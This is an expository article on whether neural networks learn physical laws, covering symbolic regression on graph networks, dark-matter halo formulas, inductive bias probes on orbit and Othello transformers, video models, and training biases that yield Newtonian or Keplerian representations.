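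Suppose the receiver has a mass of 2, the sender has a mass of 3, they are 1 unit apart and the gravitational constant is 1. The force is 6 and the receiver's acceleration is 3. If the receiver's mass is 4 instead, the force is 12 but the acceleration is still 3. The recovered formula also gives the same value in both cases, so its message is an acceleration, or what physicists call a gravitational field. In the first case, each body pulls the other with a force of 6, as Newton's third law requires, but their accelerations are 3 and 2. A reader who mistook the messages for forces would conclude that the two bodies pull on each other unequally.

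It also affects how to read the R² of 0.994 between messages and forces for this type of network. The masses in the simulations varied widely, so messages without m₁ could not have matched the full gravitational force that closely. The messages were presumably compared with the force per unit of the receiver's mass.

For springs, the message is a force. These springs exert a force that doesn't depend on mass, so the acceleration depends on m₁. The recovered formula again has no m₁, so the node function must divide by it. In both cases the edge function computes whichever quantity, force or acceleration, doesn't involve the receiver's mass, and the law determines which one that is.

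In the failed spring formula, the pull grows in proportion to distance, with no length at which the spring is at rest. In the failed 1/r formula, the pull depends on whether the sender is above or below the receiver. To count such failures fairly, Cranmer and colleagues ran PySR with fixed settings on four force laws in two and three dimensions. Tan and colleagues later tested four laws in two dimensions and fitted two message components for each, which also makes eight attempts per type of network:

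| Type of network | Correct force laws, 2020 | Correct message components, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruned | – | 8 of 8 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Tan and colleagues counted a component as correct if it had the right form, even if one direction was missing. For springs, both components of the standard network contained only Δy, so they did not describe the whole force. The KL network on 3D springs is also a success in the 2020 column but a failure in the table of formulas above. The success comes from PySR and the failure from eureqa, so the outcome can depend on the search as well as on the network.

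Tan and colleagues introduce a pruned network, which starts with 100 message components and switches off the least variable ones during training. They present it as a way to match the bottleneck without knowing the dimension of the force. But they also say the pruning continues until the message size matches that of the system, which seems to require knowing that dimension.

In the 2020 count, the L1 network failed only on charges. In 2026 it got one of two components right for both charges and the inverse-square force. Cranmer and colleagues had more success on charges with a graph network that learns energies instead of forces. From its pair term they extracted 0.0019q₁q₂/r, the correct form for the energy of two charges, plus some terms that depend only on the charges. Those terms don't affect the motion, because the charges never change and the forces depend only on how the energy changes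 with position.

### A formula for dark matter

The researchers already knew the law in all these experiments, so Cranmer and colleagues also tested the method on a problem without a known answer. They used a simulation of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which measures how much denser its surroundings are than average. A value of 1 means twice the average density.

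The simulation contained 215,854 halos. The researchers connected each halo to the others within 50 distance units (one unit is about 3 million light years) and trained a graph network with the L1 penalty. Only one of its 100 message components varied noticeably, so symbolic regression had a single message to fit. Together, the formulas for the message and the node function gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),  with  eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

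Here M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the seven Cs are constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882. A formula designed by hand, based on the halo's own mass and the total mass within 20 units, had an error of 0.121, and guessing the same value for every halo gave 0.421. A second extracted formula replaced masses with velocities, which are easier for astronomers to observe, and had an error of 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed formula.

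The new formula has seven adjustable constants, compared with three in the hand-made one. The extra constants make it more flexible, though seven are too few to memorise 200,000 halos. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops almost to zero. This is close to the sharp limit in the hand-made formula, except that the distance is fitted to the data, which may explain some of the improvement. Cranmer and colleagues found it reasonable that nearby mass should matter most, but left the formula's other features for a later study to interpret.

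They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1. The extraction produced a formula of the same form. These are the average errors:

| Model | Halos used in training | Denser halos, held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the kind of halo it was trained on, but its error more than doubled on denser halos, while the formula's error rose by only 10 per cent. One likely reason is that a network made of linear pieces extrapolates in straight lines beyond its training data, while a formula keeps the same functional form.

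The result shows that a formula can remain accurate where the network it came from does not. It is a single comparison, on one simulation with the halos divided in one way, so it cannot show how often this happens. A formula with the wrong form can also fit its data and still fail outside it. For example, y = 5t² fits every position of the dropped ball but is off by 80 metres for the thrown one.

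### Other systems and other networks

SymTorch, software that Tan and colleagues released in 2026, applies the procedure to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. It can also put the formula into the network and continue training the remaining parts.

Tan and colleagues tested it on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

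The researchers mixed x, y and z into ten signals and gave the network only those signals. The network had to compress them back into three variables and predict their rates of change. PySR then found three formulas to replace the part of the network that made the predictions. On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, the network had a squared error of 8.2 and the formulas 15.7, both tiny compared with the signals' variance of about 8,600. But over 200 trajectories from new starting points, the formulas were much more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the one trajectory it was trained on.

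The extracted formulas differ from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's choice of variables, which are mixtures of x, y and z, and partly to its imperfect learning. The choice of variables can't explain all of the difference. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and rewriting them using linear mixtures of x, y and z can't change that. Two of the three extracted formulas contain products of three variables, so they only approximate the law, even though they trace a path of the right shape.

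Another experiment used physics-informed networks, whose loss includes a penalty for violating a known equation. Given only ten data points and the equation for heat flow, one network learned how the temperature of a rod changes. SymTorch extracted sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) from it, and the exact answer is sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t). For a damped spring, SymTorch found the rate of damping exactly, but its frequency was 1.4 per cent too low and it missed a small shift in timing. The formulas are accurate, but the researchers had put the governing law into the training. Each formula solves its law for one set of starting conditions, just as a single orbit is one solution of Newton's law of gravitation.

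### Networks that become formulas

The methods described so far search for a formula after training. In *Symbolic—KAN*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) built a network that turns into a formula during training. It is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built by adding and nesting functions of one variable.

Each unit in the network forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a blend of all the functions on a fixed list, which might include x, x², sin x, cos x and eˣ. Training gradually concentrates the blend on one function. The researchers then fix that choice, discard the other functions and tune the remaining constants. Each unit is now a simple expression, so the whole network can be written out as a formula without a separate search.

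On data from F(x) = x², the network kept one unit with x and one with x². Its relative error was about 0.001 per cent, and it stayed accurate beyond the range of the training data. On the harder target sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4cos(5x), the network kept units with sin x, cos x and 1/(1 + x²), all of which appear in the target, and its error was 0.8 per cent. But it combined them into a different formula. Its output was the sum of a cosine and a 1/(1 + x²) term, each applied to the results of earlier units, whereas the target divides a sine by 1 + x².

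The same weakness appeared in physical systems. Faroughi and colleagues tested a version of the Van der Pol oscillator, a system whose damping depends on its position. They supplied the form of the equations and left three constants unknown. The network estimated two of the constants to within 0.1 per cent. The third, which sets the strength of the damping, was off by 1 per cent on a short run and 7 per cent on a longer one. The network represented only the oscillator's path, using 24 units in four layers, almost all of them sines and cosines. It can be written out as an exact expression, but a long one that describes one motion rather than the law behind it.

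On an equation that combines diffusion with a chemical reaction, the network predicted much better than two alternatives, with an error of 0.9 per cent over the wider of two ranges, compared with more than 20 per cent for each of the others. The network again approximated the exact solution, sin³(6x), with layers of mostly sines and cosines. Faroughi and colleagues say their design does not solve the problem of predicting outside the training data. They suggest using the design to choose the functions for another method, SINDy.

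### Fitting equations without a network

SINDy, short for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics, fits equations directly to data. The researcher writes a list of candidate terms, called a library, and the method expresses each variable's rate of change as a weighted sum of those terms. It favours solutions in which most of the weights are zero.

For the Lorenz system, a library could contain ten terms: a constant, the three variables and all six products of two variables. The three equations then have 30 weights, only seven of which are nonzero in the true equations. SINDy has to find those seven and their values. This is far easier than a genetic search, because the form is fixed and only the weights are unknown. This library also excludes the products of three variables that appeared in SymTorch's formulas.

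However, SINDy can only add up terms from the list. It cannot nest them or combine them into new ones, as PySR can. It also needs variables in which the law is short. Someone who measured only the ten mixed signals would first have to recover suitable variables, and researchers have combined SINDy with a neural network to do this. Tan and colleagues based their Lorenz experiment on an earlier test of such a combination. Their version needs no list of terms, but it restricts the network to a linear change of variables.

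### Faithful to the network, or true of the system

A formula extracted from a trained network may accurately describe what the network computes, the system, both, or neither, whereas a formula that SINDy fits directly to data only has to match the system.

Researchers can test whether a formula is faithful to the network by substituting it for the part it describes. Tan and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 feed-forward blocks. They compressed the inputs and outputs of some blocks, replaced those blocks with formulas, and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing one block raised perplexity from 10.8 to 11.2. Compression alone, with the original block still in place, had almost the same effect, so the formulas added hardly any error of their own. The formulas clearly failed to reproduce another block near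 the start of the model, where they raised perplexity by almost 2,000, compared with about 5 for compression alone.

A faithful formula can still be false. Tan and colleagues asked another small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to multiply three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The selection rule chose

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

The correct formula, x₀x₁, was on PySR's list, but the longer one scored higher because it also fitted some of the model's mistakes. The longer formula is wrong about multiplication. It may describe the model's answers better than x₀x₁ does, but matching those answers does not show that the model computes a sine. Researchers have also extracted nonsensical force laws from a transformer that predicted orbits accurately.

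A formula can also be more accurate than the network it came from, as with the dark matter halos. On the dense halos, the formula's average error was 0.0892 and the network's was 0.142, so their predictions must have differed. This is evidence that the formula describes the simulated halos well, and that the network had not stored the same rule for halos of that density. The last step of the procedure can increase the difference between formula and network, because refitting the constants to the original data makes the formula match the system more closely and may make it match the network less closely.

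## The case that accurate prediction does not produce laws

Cranmer and colleagues found force laws in graph networks that had a separate part for pairs of bodies and a limit on what that part could pass on. General-purpose networks, such as the transformers behind current language models, have neither feature. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words, moves or coordinates, and learns which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. Engineers use the same design for text, games and planets, so it has very little built-in knowledge of any of them. Vafa and colleagues argue that a transformer can predict a system almost perfectly without storing the law behind it. They think it instead learns heuristics, or rules of thumb, that work for the training task but fail on a new one.

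### Testing a network by teaching it something new

Vafa and colleagues test whether a network has stored a law by examining its answers rather than its internal activity. For this test, which they call an inductive bias probe, they take a network that has finished its main training (pretraining) and train it a little further on a small new task (fine-tuning). Then they look at how it answers cases they left out. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out a new planet's orbit from a few measurements, because the laws rule out most ways of continuing the path. A network that has stored the laws should generalise in the same way.

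The probe needs a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting position, which several different lists of moves can produce. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on some labelled inputs and record its predictions for others. They repeat this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the pretrained network. Two scores summarise the predictions:

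- The **same-state score** is the share of cases in which the network gives the same output to two inputs in the same state.
- The **different-state score** is the share of cases in which the network gives different outputs to two inputs in different states.

Suppose inputs a and b belong to state 1, and inputs c and d belong to state 2. The four possible labellings might produce these predictions:

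| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Ideal predictions for a, b, c, d | A flawed network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The flawed network treats c as if it belonged to state 1. The two same-state pairs, a–b and c–d, give eight comparisons over the four rows. The network's outputs agree in six, so its same-state score is 0.75, and the ideal is 1. The four different-state pairs give 16 comparisons, and the outputs differ in four, so its different-state score is 0.25. The ideal for this score is 0.5, because random labels give both states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. If 0 means guessing at random on the same-state score and always giving the same answer on the different-state score, the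 flawed network gets 0.5 on each.

Neither score is enough alone, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect same-state score, and one that guesses at random has a perfect different-state score.

A planet's state consists of continuous quantities, so for orbits the researchers use a more general version of the probe. They build an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the network treats two inputs alike when the oracle does.

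### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

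The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 small tasks, each requiring it to predict a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces directly, using the eight planets of our solar system and giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. The oracle, which found the two labelled states closest to each new one and used their forces to make its prediction, did well.

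In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They drew five samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance. The search returned these formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the network's predictions | Formula for the oracle's predictions |
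|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the network's five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a popular account, takes this to mean that such networks cannot store a stable set of laws. But the five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one set of test systems, so they all come from the same function. The formulas differ because no short formula describes that function well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. The differences aren't evidence of five laws, but they are still evidence against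 a stored law, because the search found the same formula in every sample of the oracle's predictions.

### Whether the orbits reveal the masses

A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, as it did in the graph networks' gravity formulas. In the main simulations the planets didn't pull on each other, and the star hardly moved. A planet of one thousandth of the Sun's mass therefore follows the same path as a planet of one ten-millionth, given the same start, although the force on it is 10,000 times stronger. The simulated planets covered this whole range of masses. No network, however good, could work out the strength of the force from such a sequence. (The star's mass does leave a trace, because a heavier star makes a planet complete an orbit of the same size faster.)

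This objection doesn't affect the test on our own solar system, because there the researchers scaled the forces so that the strongest one in each orbit had a magnitude of 1, which cancels the mass. At twice its closest distance from the Sun, a planet should feel a scaled force of 0.25 towards the Sun, whatever its mass. The network could work this out from the positions alone, so its poor predictions count against it.

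The objection does affect the five formulas. The researchers didn't scale the forces in that test, but they added two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data. In principle, these points are enough to work out the other forces in an orbit, because the masses stay the same and a force of 8 at distance 1 implies a force of 2 at distance 2. But the network had to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems, while the oracle received the masses directly. This makes the comparison unfair to the network, so the odd roles of the masses in its formulas are weak evidence about what it learned from orbits. The general probe has the same weakness, because its target functions include the masses.

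In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a better control, a transformer trained on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses in the same range and positions measured from each pair's centre of mass. Both masses can then be inferred from the orbits. If one body is always three times as far from the centre as the other, it has a third of the mass, and the time they take to circle each other gives the total. The researchers also made the probe easier by labelling two points in every sequence and testing the network only on the other points in those sequences. The network still did poorly, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave m₁/eʳ. This is closer to Newton's law than the other five formulas, since the force rises with one mass and falls with distance. But it falls exponentially, and the formula omits the other mass. A lack of information about the masses is therefore not the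 main reason for the failure.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained new orbit transformers of about the same size, also on pairs with comparable masses and with no masses or velocities among the tokens. Some of the networks were also trained to output the planet's angular momentum. These networks forecast orbits better, even though the forecasts didn't use that output. So the networks trained on positions alone had not learned some useful physics. Across experiments on orbits and on images of pendulums and springs, the team also found that estimating a physical quantity more accurately didn't automatically lead to better long forecasts.

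Two other objections concern how far the result extends. Liu and colleagues blame the failure on the data format, which divided the coordinates into bins. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the network, with 109 million parameters, is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, so a larger one might succeed.

Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the task in a prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of one planet around a sun at the origin and gave the strength of the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. The models had to predict the numbers for the other 440 positions.

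The mass is the same throughout a prompt, so a solver does not need to know it. In the printed example, the force multiplied by the squared distance is about 0.0212 at both of the labelled points shown. A solver who guesses an inverse-square law can divide 0.0212 by 20.28² + 15.66² to get the force at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), which is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in their training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But the test is weak evidence about today's language models, because it covered only five solar systems and three models that newer ones have since replaced.

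### A line of positions and a board game

The researchers also tested networks in two artificial worlds where the states are easy to list. The first is a lattice, a row of up to five positions. Each token moves the agent left or right or leaves it in place, and the agent can't step off either end. The second is Othello, a game where two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. The network receives only the list of moves, not the board.

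Five types of network learned to predict the next token in each world. After training, their top prediction was always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. This table gives their scores on the inductive bias probe. In each cell, the left number is for a network that started the new tasks without pretraining, and the right number is for a pretrained one.

| Type of network | Lattice, same-state | Lattice, different-state | Othello, same-state | Othello, different-state |
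|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

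On the lattice, pretraining moved four of the five networks closer to the true states on both scores. They did even better on lattices with fewer positions. The transformer performed worst among the pretrained networks.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret. For four of the networks, pretraining raised the same-state score and lowered the different-state score. Part of that fall may be harmless, since an untrained network that answers haphazardly gets a high different-state score without having learned to tell boards apart. That explanation does not fit the transformer, because pretraining left its same-state score at about 0.70 while reducing its different-state score from 0.843 to 0.624. It became more likely to confuse different boards and no better at recognising the same one.

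Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart doesn't help a network predict the next move. To test this, the researchers calculated the different-state score separately for pairs of boards with different legal moves and pairs with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 on the first group and 0.458 on the second. All five networks scored higher on pairs with different legal moves in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

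However, the grouping can't be complete. On a five-position lattice, all three moves are legal at positions 2 and 3. After one step left, the agent is at position 1 or 2, and another step left is legal only from position 2. A network that always predicts legal moves must therefore keep track of the difference, or work it out again from the list of moves.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining taught the networks something about the board. The researchers fine-tuned them to judge which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without pretraining. Pretraining helped all five networks on this task and on two similar ones, even though it hadn't improved the transformer's probe scores. One likely reason is that the probe gives each board an arbitrary label, so boards that differ by a single disc have unrelated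 labels. The number of discs changes gradually from board to board, so a network can estimate it from a rough picture of the board.

### The board inside the network

Earlier studies had found a representation of the board inside Othello networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves and used probes to read the state of each square from its internal activity. A linear probe did poorly, but a small neural network used as a probe was highly accurate. The researchers then altered the activity to match a different board, and the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This intervention tests whether the transformer uses the information, which a probe alone does not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts the result as evidence that the representation of the board causes the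 transformer's outputs.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works after all if it looks for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which is what the network records, rather than whether the disc is black or white. Simple linear changes to the network's activity were then enough to change the predicted moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board with a linear probe even from a network with one layer.

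These findings are compatible with the low scores on the inductive bias probe. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues studied what a network uses for the task it was trained on, whereas the probe measures what it uses when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error fastest, and that need not involve the representation of the board.

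The evidence from altered activity is also limited, because the researchers judged success by the legal moves the network predicted. The experiments therefore show most clearly that the network uses the parts of the board that affect legal moves. The network may also work out the state of the board unsystematically. Vafa and colleagues cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by Karvonen, Rager and two colleagues, which found many separate rules of thumb in such a network. A network like this can represent the board accurately in its activity without having stored the short set of rules by which Othello boards change.

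### Balls on video

One test with video networks does not involve the missing masses. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue simulated videos of simple shapes that obey the laws of mechanics. In the easiest case, a ball moves sideways at a constant speed. The network is given three frames, which are enough to determine the speed, and has to generate the rest. The law is the ball's step rule without gravity, y(next) = 2·y(now) − y(before), and it holds at every speed.

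For balls like those in its training videos, the best network had a speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method introduces. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data and larger networks reduced the error within the training range but had no consistent effect outside it. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

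Kang and colleagues then looked at how the networks fail. They trained one only on slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between the two groups. When given a ball of medium speed, it made the ball speed up or slow down towards the speeds in one of the groups. With a narrower gap, the network usually kept the right speed. Another network was trained only on fast balls moving in both directions. When given a slow ball moving to the right, it sometimes made the ball turn round. The researchers conclude that the networks imitate the most similar training example. Colour mattered most to this similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square as soon as it began generating its own frames.

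The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers made videos of simulated scenes in which four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, fell and collided. For combinations missing from the training data, people judged that 67 per cent of the videos generated by a network trained on 6 combinations looked physically impossible, compared with 18 per cent for 30 combinations and 10 per cent for 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. So a network can become much more useful without storing the law if its training data leave fewer gaps.

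The result for balls at constant speed is strong evidence for the general claim, because the law is very simple and the network had all the information it needed. But Kang and colleagues' largest network had 456 million parameters and was trained only on simulated shapes. Commercial video generators are trained on far more varied material, and descriptions of them conflict. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with videos of a bouncing basketball that respect gravity and conserve momentum. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video networks capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt mentioned it. A realistic basketball video is weak evidence either way, since the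 training data probably contains many similar videos.

The same pattern appears in networks that fill in missing values in tables of data they weren't trained on. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) found that such networks interpolate physical measurements well but show no sign of using the units. Units restrict the form a law can take. For example, an acceleration multiplied by the square of a time gives a length, so the distance a ball falls can be proportional to gt² but not to gt³.

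### Predicting one step or several

None of these experiments shows whether the fault lies with prediction in general or with the particular kind of prediction used in training. Detkov and Thomson (2026) separated these possibilities in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a simple rule. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. They trained networks on 95 per cent of the transitions and tested them on the other 5 per cent, all of which follow from the rule and the training transitions.

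When predicting one step at a time with every state visible, transformers and two other types of network learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on the rest. Larger transformers and more computing power didn't help. In 64 per cent of their errors, the networks answered as if two different actions had the same effect.

Detkov and Thomson then trained on the same paths but hid the intermediate states, so the network had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the untrained transitions rose to 96 per cent for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and actions that equal two others in sequence. In a simulated 3D room, where the order of a step forward and a step to the right makes no difference, accuracy rose from 51 to 93 per cent.

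So the networks could learn these rules from prediction alone, but predicting the next visible state didn't lead them to do so. This may help explain why the orbit and Othello networks differ. An orbit sequence shows every position, and the transformer can predict the next one by continuing the curve. An Othello sequence lists only moves, so a network has to infer the board from them, and researchers have found a representation of the board inside such networks.

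With either form of training, the networks still failed to learn that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. They were also less accurate when they had to infer one missing transition before they could infer another. A transformer trained on paths of two actions got 95 per cent of the one-step inferences right but only 49 per cent of the two-step ones. Training on paths of four actions raised the two-step score to 95 per cent.

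## The case that weak, general biases are enough

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly, but they could not get a law of gravitation out of it. One response is to build mechanics into the network, as the designers of graph networks and Hamiltonian networks do. Liu and colleagues take a position in between. They kept a generic transformer and gave it three biases, none of which mentions gravity or the Sun:

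- **Spatial smoothness:** nearby positions should have similar representations.
- **Stability:** small errors in the input should not grow.
- **Temporal locality:** the next position should depend only on the recent past.

They report that a transformer with biases toward smoothness and stability fits ellipses, and that adding a bias toward locality makes it compute forces. They think a network needs these biases to learn a law, but that its designer needs to know little about the law itself.

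### Nearby positions

Vafa and colleagues' transformer read each coordinate as one of 7,000 bin labels and had only a rough map of space (a probe R² of about 0.86). Using more bins makes a good map harder to learn, because each label appears less often in the data. If a million coordinates are spread evenly, about 7,800 fall in each bin when there are 128 bins, but only about 140 when there are 7,000.

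To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simple sine waves. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and fitted a formula to the results:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

The left side is the map's shortfall from a perfect score. Doubling the data cuts it by a little more than half, and doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. Going from 128 bins to 7,000, a 55-fold increase, therefore multiplies the predicted shortfall by about 200. With a million tokens, it would rise from 0.00004 to 0.0085. Making up for the extra bins would take about 100 times as much data. These figures are rough because 7,000 bins is outside the range of the fit.

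The formula does not explain why the map of the orbits was so poor. For 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth. The measured shortfall was 0.14, more than a million times larger. Either the formula works for sine waves but not for orbits, or something besides the number of bins made the map poor.

The fix is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The network also predicts numbers and learns from the squared error, so 7.3 and 7.4 are close together from the start. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to a lack of stability.

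### Errors that accumulate

To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer with continuous coordinates 50 true positions of a planet and let it generate the next 50. The first predictions were accurate, but the errors grew quickly, and the predicted orbit often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity.

Even a perfect rule can behave this way. A body with no force acting on it follows the rule y(next) = 2·y(now) − y(before). Suppose its true positions are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, but the network predicts 20.1 for the third. The rule then gives 30.2 and 40.3, so the error grows by 0.1 at every step, although the network makes no further mistake. In training, the network always receives true positions, so its errors don't carry over into later predictions.

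Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, while still requiring the network to predict the true next position. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. Errors still accumulated when there was less noise, and more noise obscured the motion. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when the training set was large. Vafa and colleagues used a very large training set, which may be why they preferred bins.

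The noise also affects which method of prediction works best. Suppose a body moves at constant speed in a straight line and each recorded position has an independent error of typical size σ. Applying the step rule to the last two positions gives a typical error of 2.2σ, while fitting a straight line through the last 100 gives about 0.2σ. Training with noise to improve stability therefore rewards a network for fitting a curve through a long history, which conflicts with a bias toward using only the most recent positions.

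### Two positions or a hundred

The number of past positions a transformer can use is its context length. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and probed them for two sets of quantities. One was the gravitational force. The other described the ellipse: the lengths of its two axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the Sun. They probed many places inside each network and reported the best R² for each quantity:

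| Quantity | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. Between these two context lengths, networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. An R² of 0.9 means a typical error of about 32 per cent of a quantity's spread, compared with 3 per cent for 0.999. So each network contains a precise version of one set of quantities and a rough version of the other.

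The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its robustness to noise. That explanation fits the straight-line example. An engineer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would discard the one supposed to have found the forces. Accuracy can mislead in video models too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested how a video generator's simulated objects respond to shaking. Removing some small components raised the error for one object 4.5-fold, mostly because the object behaved as if its length were 0.90 of the true value. The object still passed the same tests of its dynamics, so the network had kept the law but got a constant wrong.

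Ziming Liu, the orbit paper's first author, does not regard the Keplerian network as a failure. In a commentary, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu notes that people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. When a network has only one task, several world models may do it equally well. Liu also presents Keplerian learning as the answer to Vafa and colleagues, but this claim goes beyond what the experiments show, because the Keplerian networks had continuous coordinates and noisy training, while the network of Vafa and colleagues had neither and lacked even a good map of positions.

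### What the force probe adds

The R² of 0.999 is the main evidence that the short-context network computes forces. But for short time steps, the laws of motion give

r(next) − 2·r(now) + r(before) ≈ (Δt)² · acceleration

The left side contains only the network's two inputs and the output it is trained to produce. It follows, though Liu and colleagues do not say so, that if a network predicts the next position accurately and still carries both inputs at the same layer, a linear probe can read the acceleration by combining the three positions with weights of 1, −2 and 1. For a planet of fixed mass, the force is a constant multiple of the acceleration.

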